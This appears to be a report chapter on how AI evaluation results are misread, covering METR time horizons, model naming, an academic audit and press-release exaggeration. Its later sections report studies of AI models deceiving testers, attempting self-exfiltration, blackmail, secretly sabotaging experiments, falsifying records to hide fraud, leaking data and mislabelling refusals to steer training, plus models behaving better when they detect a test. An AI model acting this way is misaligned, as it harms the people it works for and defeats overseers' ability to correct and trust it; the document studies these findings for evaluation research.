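Yu and colleagues illustrate severity with a copyright example. They multiply a failure rate of 0.6% by the share of queries that try to get round a model's safeguards (1%), the share of infringements that lead to a lawsuit (0.2%), 3.6 million queries a year and average damages of $31,591. The result is about $14,000 a year. They treat this only as an order-of-magnitude estimate, but it shows that a failure rate that sounds negligible can still cost money.

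Including exposure creates another number that headline writers can misuse. In a trial benchmark about teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues estimated that the "potential-harm burden" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in conversations about suicide attempts was about 14 times that of Claude Sonnet 5. Both models gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time. The burdens differed mainly because the researchers assumed that far more teenagers use ChatGPT. Per estimated conversation, Claude Sonnet 5's burden was somewhat higher. The 14-fold difference is relevant to a regulator deciding which company to call first, but not to a parent choosing a chatbot.

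### Safety scores that rise with ability

A safety score can also measure something other than safety. In 2024, Ren, Basart and colleagues popularised the word "safetywashing" in AI research for presenting improvements in a model's general ability as progress in safety. They compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks and tests of general ability, and found that models with greater general ability also scored higher on many of the safety benchmarks. A developer could therefore improve a model's general ability, publish the safety scores that rose as a result, and take credit for safety work it had not done.

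Two years later, Yu and colleagues still listed this among the reasons to doubt that safety scores measure safety, but their own data suggest that the problem varies by benchmark. Meta's smaller Llama 3 model refused 71% of harmful requests, while the larger, more capable one refused 65%. OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 53%, while the older GPT-4 Turbo refused 72%. These refusal rates don't just follow ability. They have a different weakness, which is that a model can refuse more harmful requests by refusing more of everything.

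Ability can also push a score in the other direction, as it did for the weaker models in UC Riverside's desktop tests. A reader who sees a single safety score can't tell whether a model behaved well or got that score because of its high or low ability.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Time horizons avoid some of these problems because METR does not present them as a measure of safety. They have become the standard way to describe how fast AI is improving. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) credits METR's chart with helping to start calls for a slowdown in AI development.

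A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes with a stated probability. In early 2026, METR measured this with 228 tasks, mostly in software, that take people from about a second to 30 hours. Skilled professionals typically made about four timed attempts at a task, and METR averaged the times of the successful ones. For the 29% of tasks without a usable human time, METR relied on an expert's estimate. Each model tried each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or failure.

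METR fits a curve to each model's results:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. To find the horizon for another success rate, one rearranges the formula:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β(ln h − ln t)

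For a success rate of 80%, p ÷ (1 − p) is 4. Solving for t gives:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Because β is positive, (1/4)^(1/β) is always less than 1, so the 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon. The gap is bigger when the curve is shallower.

METR's figures for GPT-5, for example, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, as relayed in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The first is 5.5 times the second, so β is about 0.81. With that value, the curve predicts the success rate for tasks of any length.

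| Human time for the task | Predicted success rate for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

"GPT-5 can do two-hour tasks" and "GPT-5 can do 25-minute tasks" describe the same curve. The formula would also give a 99% horizon of about 29 seconds, but that figure is too unreliable to quote. To measure such a high success rate, METR would need around 300 varied tasks of each length, and even a few faulty tasks would spoil the result.

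A model with a 50% success rate may consistently succeed at some tasks and fail at others, rather than having an even chance at each. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases, a model either succeeded in all its attempts at a task or failed in all of them. If attempts had been independent, this would have happened in about 60% of cases. A model that fails a task will therefore often fail again when a user retries it.

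### The interval around 4 hours 49 minutes

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is 11 times the bottom, or three and a half doublings. METR had measured one doubling every seven months in its original paper, so the range covers about two years of progress at that pace.

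People repeat a single figure much more readily than the interval around it. Even the summary of AXRP's interview with a METR researcher, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), gave "4 hours and 50 minutes" without the interval.

METR calculates the interval by repeatedly drawing a random selection of task families, tasks and attempts from its data and recalculating the horizon. The interval is wide because there are few long tasks, so the result depends heavily on which ones are included. A 2025 critique, *How to game the METR plot*, counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models, so one or two extra successes could raise a horizon significantly. Many of the 14 were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning jobs, which AI companies train their models to do anyway. The critic doubted that the results would carry over to other work, but did not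 accuse the companies of cheating.

Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that he had no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are a little more precise, because the same odd tasks affect all of them, but he saw little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

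### Working alone, other jobs and delegation

Kwa wrote the note because people were overstating the precision of time horizons and drawing conclusions the evidence did not support. The hours in a time horizon are how long the tasks would take a person, but people often misread them as how long a model can work without supervision. Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier*, for example, explains the measurement as "How long can the model keep working on its own?" When models solve METR's tasks, they are usually much faster than people, so a model with a five-hour horizon may never have worked for five hours.

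Another mistake is to apply the figure to all jobs. METR's tasks are mostly software and research problems with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. They require little knowledge of a particular company or its code. METR found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require looking at a screen and using a computer. A software horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes would shrink to three to seven minutes on such tasks. Kwa estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

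In some fields, the time a task takes a human may be the wrong scale. OpenAI found that the price of a freelance software job, which ought to reflect the hours it takes, did not correlate with whether a model could do it. Kwa still did not know why. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study that found that human time poorly predicts AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

A model with a horizon of five hours fails half the time on five-hour tasks, yet *AI Doubling Rate*, a page of course material, says that the best systems can "reliably" complete tasks of up to about five hours. Assuming that such a model can take over any shorter job is the mistake most likely to cost someone money. Kwa noted that some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, especially where errors are costly or hard to spot. He added that doubling a model's horizon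 does not double how much it can automate. The model may need help half as often, but the remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix.

Newer models have not removed this gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own office. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its index of general ability. A model can fall short of that standard and still do much of the job, so this result is not evidence that the models were useless.

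### Modelling choices

In March 2026, METR published a note on how much its methods affected its time horizon estimates. The note mainly used Claude Opus 4.6, the model with the longest horizon at the time. METR had just corrected a software mistake that made the curves too shallow, which shortened the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
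| Standard method, after the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | about 9 h |
| Adjusted for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the adjustment | 5 h 20 min |

Counterintuitively, giving a model credit for extra successes can shorten its 50% horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, and the formula can account for this only by making the whole curve shallower. A shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so failures on easy tasks raise the 50% horizon. They lower the 80% horizon, which nearly doubled, to over two hours, when METR removed those failures.

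The drop to 7 hours 11 minutes comes almost entirely from a few public machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. METR suspected that this just showed how much a few tasks can affect the result.

All these figures fall inside the confidence interval, but only because it is so wide. Cotra (2026) gave it as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally.

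News about time horizons mostly covers the record-holder, which makes the problem worse. The model with the longest measured horizon is probably very good, but it probably also had some luck, for the same reason that the worst of 16 identical models scores 59%. METR's corrections mostly shortened the record, as one would expect, but corrections can also lengthen horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for people's failed attempts at the tasks, which METR leaves out, and the horizons became 28% to 47% longer.

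Nguyen and Fithian raised a different objection, about what a longer horizon means. They reanalysed METR's results for 26 models and estimated how hard each task was for AI. Difficulty rose steadily with the time people took over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart. This is a reason to be careful with ratios of task length. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, called some tasks 5,400 times "harder" than others, when METR had measured only that they take people 5,400 times as long.

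### The trend is firmer than its points

Much of this uncertainty does not affect estimates of how fast horizons are growing. If METR has overestimated every human time by a factor of two, every horizon is twice as long as it should be, but horizons of 2, 4 and 8 hours double as often as horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours. ErnestScribbler found that errors of a plausible size could change individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Nguyen and Fithian criticized the individual points but did not challenge the exponential growth.

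The long period also makes the estimated growth rate less sensitive to error in the latest measurement. If GPT-2, from February 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, reaching 4 hours 49 minutes by November 2025 took about 13 doublings in 81 months, or one every 6.2 months. The top of the interval for Opus 4.5 is eleven times the bottom, but the doubling time would only vary from 5.3 months at the top to 6.9 months at the bottom. Kwa stands by this long-run slope of one doubling every six to seven months and regards it as the most important result of the work.

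Errors that grow with task length are more serious, because they change the slope of the trend line instead of shifting the whole line. Most of METR's longest tasks have estimated rather than measured times, and a colleague of Kwa's warned that this could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it had, those tasks would take a typical professional longer than METR's figures imply, and AI would be improving faster than the chart shows.

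Growth rates calculated from short stretches of the trend are nearly as unreliable as single data points. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and the increase in time horizon from about 5 hours to 12 implies a doubling every two months. Using the figure for private tasks only, the doubling time is about five months. Cotra had predicted in January 2026 that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but after seeing the result for Opus 4.6 she called such forecasts "much too conservative". In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on a new and harder set of tasks. The two sets of tasks are not strictly comparable, but the January forecast held up better than the Opus 4.6 result had suggested.

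Kinniment and colleagues also estimated that horizons were now doubling about every 3.6 months. The choice of period greatly changes a forecast made by extending the line.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (METR's 2025 paper, from 2019 on) | 3.3-fold | 11-fold |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 64-fold |
| 3.6 months (METR, November 2026) | 10-fold | about 100-fold |

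Growth does seem to have sped up. An early 2026 post, *metr time horizons now 10x year*, had already contrasted a tenfold annual increase with a threefold one before 2024. But the faster rate is based on fewer years of data and on the long tasks whose human completion times are least certain. Starting from 27 hours, models would reach a working month (167 hours) in autumn 2027 if their time horizon doubled every 3.6 months, or in mid-2028 if it doubled every seven months. Kwa's extrapolation from the older trend had given 2030.

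Some reports of the November update failed to distinguish the periods. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) and Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) both stated that the original chart had shown a doubling every four months. The original figure was seven months. A reader who compares four months with 3.6 will conclude that little has changed, when the pace has nearly doubled. Faisal's headline overstates the result, since 27 hours is about three and a half working days and the headline gives no success rate. To their credit, both articles gave prominence to the less impressive half of the update. For example, METR had asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

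The harshest recent criticism concerns AI's performance outside benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own research work. He calculated that forecasts based on METR's chart overstate the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google. When he used the strongest models instead of matching ones, the factors rose to 133 and 177.

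The larger factors depend on a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. Naam reconstructed it from a different index of AI ability; METR did not measure it. The figure is almost the same as the 27 hours that METR reported for 50% success. If METR's 80% horizon is still about a fifth of its 50% horizon, it would be a little over five hours. Naam's figures imply a horizon of about 12 minutes for OpenAI's internal work, so the gap would be around 27-fold rather than 133-fold.

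A 27-fold gap is still very large, and it fits Kwa's warning that tidy, checkable tasks are unlike most real work. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts had predicted. Four months is a short time over which to judge a trend, as it was for the leap from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. His evidence doesn't show that METR's chart is wrong about the tasks it covers, but anyone who extends the line to predict when AI will take over research needs to explain why progress on those tasks should carry over to research.

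## Which model was tested

Each point on METR's chart represents one named model, such as Claude Opus 4.6. Headlines and abstracts often use less exact names, which may refer to a company, a product, a family of models, one version, one size, an unfinished copy or particular settings. A finding that is correct for one of these can be badly wrong for another with the same name.

### What one name can cover

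NIST's 2025 warning about "DeepSeek" covered three of the company's models. Two of them, R1 and R1-0528, have nearly the same name because the second is a revision of the first, with a date (28 May) as its suffix. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, a report on another Chinese model, lists all three.

| Tasks solved | R1 | R1-0528 | V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 16.7% | 35.5% | 40.0% |
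| CVE-Bench (cybersecurity) | 26.7% | 36.0% | 36.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 25.4% | 44.6% | 54.8% |
| GPQA (science questions) | 72.6% | 81.3% | 79.3% |
| MMMLU (general knowledge, many languages) | 82.7% | 81.9% | 82.2% |

On Cybench, R1-0528 solved more than twice as many tasks as R1. The improvement from R1-0528 to V3.1 was much smaller, even though V3.1 got a new name. A claim in June 2025 that "R1" was poor at hacking would have been true only of the original model. The three models score almost the same on MMMLU, so confusing them does no harm there. NIST also called R1-0528 the most censored Chinese model it had tested, so a finding about censorship in one R1 does not apply to the other.

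A product name can be even vaguer. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of academic papers that test language models, found 995 papers from 2025 and early 2026 whose best model appeared to be GPT-3.5 or older. Only 207 named GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Most of the rest used only the name "ChatGPT", which has run on many models since 2022.

Models in one family can behave very differently. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a scenario in which a company founder wants to hide a payment to himself. Gemini 3 Flash altered the company's records in 13 of 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. A summary that said "Gemini helps cover up fraud" would be fairly accurate for Gemini 3 Flash but wrong for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

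Results can also differ between versions of a model, although small samples make the difference easy to exaggerate. In another of these scenarios, the older Grok 4 sent a company's confidential test data to outsiders in one run, while Grok 4.3 did so in none of 20. By Wilson's method, no leaks in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%, so this is weak evidence that the newer version is better.

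Developers also sell each generation in several sizes. Anthropic published one system card for Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, but ran most of its alignment tests only on Opus 4. In the tests it ran on both models, Sonnet 4 seemed "much more robustly aligned". Sonnet 4 also had lower blackmail rates than Opus 4 in the June study.

Developers often test several snapshots of a model before release, each a copy saved at one point in training. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* reports scores from more than one version of the model under the name "Claude Haiku 4.5". Anthropic tested bias and resistance to hijacking on a nearly finished snapshot, and alignment on the final model. For dangerous capabilities such as biology, it tested several snapshots and published the scores of whichever did best overall, because the highest scores give the best idea of what the model might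 be capable of. That reasoning is sensible, and the released model's results did not differ significantly.

Finally, which of two models is safer can depend on how the customer configures them. Anthropic measured how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted hijacking while operating a computer. Without additional safeguards, Sonnet 4.5 did better, at 78.0% against 72.2%. With the safeguards on, Haiku 4.5 did better, at 92.4% against 82.6%.

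### The Frontier Lag audit

Gringras and Salahshoor set out to measure how far the models in academic papers lag behind the best ones available, and how often researchers write about "AI" in general despite that lag. They searched OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly work, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that mentioned language models, and found 112,303 candidates. They kept 18,574 that tested at least one named model on a practical task, such as diagnosis, legal questions or programming, and reported a numerical result. A DeepSeek model read the titles and abstracts, as well as the full text of 4,766 papers available in a usable form.

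For a common scale they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number and sets GPT-5 at 150. The calculation for each paper was:

gap = index of the best model available on the test date − index of the best model in the paper

The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which a gap could be calculated. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 142.0 and Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.9, a difference of 7.9 points. The index of the best available model rose by about 12.5 points a year over this period, so 10.45 points is roughly ten months of progress.

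Only 18.4% of the full texts gave a test date. Where Gringras and Salahshoor had no date, they assumed the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. The size of the calculated gap depends heavily on this assumption.

| Test date | Median gap |
|---|---|
| Assumed to be the publication date | 14.84 |
| Assumed to be 180 days earlier | 10.45 |
| Assumed to be 365 days earlier | 3.83 |
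| Stated in the paper (746 papers) | 3.52 |

Gringras and Salahshoor chose 180 days because it is about the usual time between submitting a paper and seeing it published. But researchers test models before they submit, so the assumption probably places many tests too late, when better models were already out, and makes the gap look larger than it was. The 3.52 figure avoids this problem and amounts to only three or four months of progress, but it relies on papers that gave dates, which are unusual. About 28% of medical papers gave one, compared with 5% of coding papers. The gap exists under every assumption, and the abstract includes both figures, but someone who quotes only the 10.45 is quoting the less certain one.

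They also found that the gap was widening by about four points a year, and that authors often had a stronger model from the same family available. In 4,014 papers, such a model had come out within 90 days of the one tested, and the median difference was 12.63 points. That median depends heavily on one release date. In most of these papers, the two models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whose dates in the database are exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI's own release date for GPT-4 is one day earlier, and using it puts the pair outside the limit and lowers the median to 8.54.

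The audit's other main result is that an estimated 52.5% of the abstracts made class-level claims, meaning conclusions about AI or language models in general (95% confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%). The DeepSeek model had found such claims in only about 42% of abstracts. Gringras and Salahshoor adjusted the total after labelling a sample themselves and finding that the model had missed about a quarter of the claims. Using only one researcher's labels would have given 50.2% or 58.6%, depending on the researcher. The odds that an abstract makes a class-level claim rose by 23% a year, enough to raise a share of 50% to 55% in one year.

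Even the full text of a paper often omits details about the model tested. Many recent models can either reason at length before answering or reply at once, and the choice can greatly affect the result. Among papers that tested such models, 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts disclosed whether reasoning was on. Only about 1% of full texts disclosed every setting that applied. Reporting is better in some areas. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a review of 159 medical papers in leading journals, 97% of which gave the model version and 51% the date.

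An invented example shows how a claim can grow. A study tests GPT-4o mini, a small model, without reasoning or web search. Its abstract concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper then reports that "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". No real paper was traced through this process, and the choice not to name one as a bad example was deliberate.

The audit covers studies of practical ability rather than safety tests, and nobody has done a similar count of class-level claims in the safety literature. Its search also missed many papers, capturing about 60% of the relevant ones in two large subject areas. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any experiment with a newer model, so the audit does not show that any conclusion would change. They expected papers with unfavourable conclusions to rely on weaker models, but detected no difference. This finding matters because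 people often respond to disappointing results by saying that the researchers only tested an old model.

Safety tests of older models are likely to understate what the newest models could help a criminal do. They may also overstate a fault that a developer has since corrected, or miss one that appeared later.

### Apollo's advice on an early Claude Opus 4

Whether a test used a snapshot or the released product matters most when the result is alarming. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot for sabotage and deception. Apollo found more strategic deception than in any frontier model it had studied. In some runs the snapshot tried to write self-spreading programs, fabricated legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself, though Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice. Apollo advised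 against deploying "this model either internally or externally".

Anthropic published this advice in the system card and explained that the snapshot had been far too willing to obey harmful instructions in the system prompt, a problem Anthropic had not yet corrected in that version. Apollo told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost" in most of its tests, and never used an ordinary prompt asking for a helpful, honest assistant. Anthropic believed that excessive obedience explained most but not all of Apollo's findings, and still called the increase over Claude Sonnet 3.7 "highly concerning".

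Anthropic then worked on the obedience problem, but it had no results from Apollo's tests for the finished model. It concluded from similar scenarios of its own that Opus 4 now behaved roughly like other models already in use. That inference is reasonable and came from people who knew the model well, but those people also wanted to release it.

At least one problem remained after the correction. If Opus 4 believed it had already begun copying itself out of Anthropic's servers, it would generally continue. Anthropic linked this to the same excessive obedience and wrote that the behaviour was "still largely present in the final model" because targeted training had come very late. Anthropic did not consider this an immediate threat, since Opus 4 rarely started such attempts and the company trusted its security to stop them.

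Some journalists preserved the distinction. Fortune (2025) wrote that Apollo had advised against deploying "an early version of Claude Opus 4". TechCrunch's headline was also accurate, *A safety institute advised against releasing an early version of Anthropic’s Claude*, but the article called the tested model "Opus 4" and said it "appeared to be much more proactive" in its attempts at subversion than past models. A reader who remembers only that sentence will attribute the result to the released model.

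Dismissing the finding because it came from an early version would be just as misleading. A critic in the forum discussion *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* called it strange to pay for Apollo's assessment, receive that advice and then not hire Apollo again to test the final model. The critic also thought that other companies, which admitted no such risks, were far worse. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* lists Apollo among the outside testers, but a test of a later model can't show how the released Opus 4 would have done.

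Apollo advised against deploying an early snapshot of Opus 4 after it deceived at high rates in tests designed to encourage deception. An accurate summary should also include Anthropic's statement that it reduced the main cause before release, and the fact that nobody published the results of the same tests on the final model.

### Blackmail in later Claude models

The blackmail finding also belongs to particular models, and Anthropic has since published results for their successors.

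| Model | Result in the blackmail test | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 (May 2025) | Up to 96% | Anthropic had adjusted the prompts to produce harm |
| Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Near zero | Anthropic had trained it on similar scenarios |
| Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) | Zero, as reported in 2026 | Similar training, and it often recognised the test |
| Opus 4.5 and later (from November 2025) | Zero | The test covers only a few situations |

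In May 2026 Kutasov and colleagues wrote that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had achieved a perfect score, meaning that none resorted to blackmail. Anthropic was less confident in its original system card for Haiku 4.5. It declined to publish full results for the blackmail test and two related ones because the model had so often written that it was probably being tested, which Anthropic said had "largely invalidated" the three scenarios. It described the model's behaviour as almost perfect, with a handful of bad cases that may have been misunderstandings. The two accounts are compatible if none of the bad cases was blackmail, but a reader of the 2026 summary would not guess that Anthropic had once declined to rely on the result.

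The training is a second reason for caution. In the longer version of their study, Kutasov and colleagues wrote that Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were the only released models that Anthropic had trained on scenarios similar to the test. They now consider such training risky because it can stop the behavior that testers look for without fixing much of the underlying fault. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

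For Opus 4.5 and later models, Anthropic used training material that looked nothing like the test. It included conversations in which the model advises a person facing an ethical dilemma, and fiction about AI systems that behave well. A score of zero after this kind of training is better evidence of a real change. However, the training data for these newer models may have included descriptions of the blackmail scenario. Kutasov and colleagues could rule that out for Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 because those models' initial training on text came before the study was published.

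Anthropic's researchers also measured how recognising a test affects Sonnet 4.5's behaviour. When they suppressed the internal signals associated with that recognition, the model's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%, Lynch and colleagues report. Some of its good behaviour therefore depended on noticing the test. But 7% is still far below Sonnet 4's 79% under both pressures, so noticing the test probably does not explain most of the improvement.

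Other percentages in the 2026 study are easy to attribute to the wrong model. Kutasov and colleagues describe reductions from 22% to 15% and from 22% to 3%. The 22% is Sonnet 4's average rate across blackmail and two other kinds of misconduct, while the 15% and 3% are the rates for experimental copies that Anthropic trained further. A fall in the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% also comes from experimental models, so none of these figures shows an improvement from one product to another.

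The Jerusalem Post described the overall trend correctly but mixed up the evidence. It attributed misconduct "in as many as 96% of tested scenarios" to pre-release tests of Opus 4, but that figure comes from the June study and is a share of runs, not scenarios. It also reported that newer models had perfect scores and that Anthropic still considered the problem unsolved, which is more than many short summaries would include.

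"Claude blackmails" is therefore wrong as a description of current Claude models in this test. It was always too broad, because even Opus 4 never blackmailed in the control runs. It is also wrong to say that the problem is solved. Kutasov and colleagues warned that a score of zero on the present tests is "not a guarantee of safety across all possible situations", and the result covers only Claude, not newer versions of the Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models that blackmailed in 2025.

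### The failures of summer 2026

Only months after that announcement, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, described new kinds of misconduct. They were looking for failures, and tested models from six developers in simulated workplaces. In one scenario, an agent objects to an AI experiment it has to run. In another, it helps a founder with a hidden payment. In a third, an AI company is about to publish a misleading safety result, and the researchers counted how often the agent leaked confidential information to outsiders.

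In a separate experiment, models had to judge whether another AI had followed its operator's instructions. The other AI had refused for ethical reasons, so the correct label was "non-compliant". But the judging models learned that this label would help train future models not to refuse.

| Model | Secretly sabotaged the experiment | Altered records | Leaked information | Gave the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
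| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 82% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 12% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 14% |

No model did worst on every measure. Sonnet 4.6 never altered the records but gave the wrong label in 82% of its judgements. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged most accurately but also sabotaged most often. A journalist who reported only one measure could describe Claude as either the most or the least honest model.

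Lynch and colleagues warned against using the results to rank models. They refined each scenario against particular models, so a low rate in another model may only mean that they had not found a version that would elicit the behaviour. For the labelling experiment, they chose refusals about mass surveillance and the treatment of AI systems, subjects on which Claude models tend to hold firm views.

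The labelling experiment shows that the stated consequence affected the answer. When the researchers told Opus 4.8 that the opposite label would count against future models, its error rate on the same transcripts fell from 74% to 3%. Stricter instructions with a precise definition of compliance also helped a great deal, and the same model then gave the correct label 92% of the time.

Even the 74% error rate depends on how much text Opus 4.8 was allowed to produce. Under the researchers' first limit, the model often ran out of space before reaching an answer, and its error rate was 50%. When they roughly tripled the limit, nearly all the unfinished answers disappeared and the rate rose to 74%. Both rates are correct for the same model on the same task.

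The improvement on blackmail still stands, but these failures show that a good score on one test of misconduct is a poor guide to performance on others. Like the 96% figure, these results are not estimates of ordinary behaviour.

### When a general claim is justified

Some general claims about AI are reasonable, because people make decisions about whole categories of technology and some findings do apply widely. Gringras and Salahshoor accept this. They counted every general claim equally, but they point out that a claim based on many leading models deserves more trust than one based on a single weak model with minimal settings. They suggest grading such claims by the number of models, the variety of families and how close the models are to the best available.

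In the sabotage scenario, each of the 12 models, which came from six developers, interfered with the experiment without permission in at least 2 of its 20 runs, usually by pausing or changing it and telling the team. A summary can fairly say that leading models from every developer in the study sometimes overrode their instructions in this situation. It would not be fair to say that "AI models secretly sabotage research", because Gemini 3.1 Pro was responsible for 11 of the 12 secret cases.

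However, agreement between models is weaker evidence when the models are related. All 16 models in the 2025 study leaked the defence blueprints at least once. If they were a random sample of all language models, Wilson's method would put the share that can leak in this way at 81% or more. But several came from the same company, and developers train on much of the same text with similar methods, so the 16 may provide little more information than five or six unrelated models. A shared cause supports a general claim about models built in the current way, but that claim may fail once developers change their methods, as Anthropic did after Claude 4.

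How much evidence a general claim needs also depends on its form. One success may be enough to show that AI can do something, and newer models will not make that claim false. Showing that AI cannot diagnose a particular disease requires evidence that the best available model fails even with suitable tools and settings, and the next release could refute the claim. Claims about what AI tends to do need a date as well as a list of models, because newer models may do it more or less often.

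A newer version of a model may well have inherited the same fault, so "That was an old model" is a fair reply only if someone has tested the new one. Anthropic reran its blackmail test on later Claude models, so it could say that they had stopped blackmailing. After Apollo tested an early version of Opus 4, Anthropic could say only that it believed the final version had improved.

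## Whether authors, press offices, journalists or chatbots add the exaggeration

Journalists usually get the blame when a finding is exaggerated on its way to the public. The best evidence on whether they deserve it comes from comparisons of papers, press releases and news stories about the same health studies.

### Press releases in health research

For *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues collected the 462 health-related press releases that Britain's 20 leading research universities issued in 2011 about published studies. They also collected the journal papers behind the releases and 668 national press stories.

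The researchers took each paper as the baseline and looked for press releases and news stories that went beyond it. They rated advice on four levels, from none to explicit advice addressed to the reader. For studies that had found only a correlation, they rated the wording on a seven-point scale that included "associated with", "might increase" and "can increase", and ended at "increases". For studies of animals, cells or computer simulations, they checked whether the release or story extended the findings to people. Two people coded about a quarter of the material, and their codes matched in 91% of cases.

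| Kind of exaggeration | Releases that exaggerated | Stories that exaggerated when the release did | Stories that exaggerated when it did not | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger advice | 40% | 58% | 17% | 6.5 |
| Cause claimed from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% | 20 |
| Conclusions about people from non-human studies | 36% | 86% | 10% | 56 |

Journalists added exaggeration in 10% to 18% of the stories where the press release had none. But a rough calculation from these rates suggests that between 70% and 90% of the exaggerated stories followed a release that was already exaggerated. Conclusions about people were about nine times as common in the news after an exaggerated release (86% against 10%). The study reports this difference as an odds ratio of 56, which is easy to misread as "56 times as common".

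Sumner and colleagues held scientists, rather than press officers, mainly responsible for exaggeration in press releases, because most universities issue a release only after the scientists have approved it. They also thought their estimates of how often releases exaggerate were probably too low, because they compared each release with its paper, which misses any exaggeration in the paper itself.

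None of this proves that the releases caused the exaggerated stories. Some studies may be easy to exaggerate. If there is a hint of a cure in a paper's discussion section, a press officer and a journalist could both overstate it in the same way, even if the journalist never opened the release. Researchers have to vary the wording of releases at random to find out whether it affects the stories.

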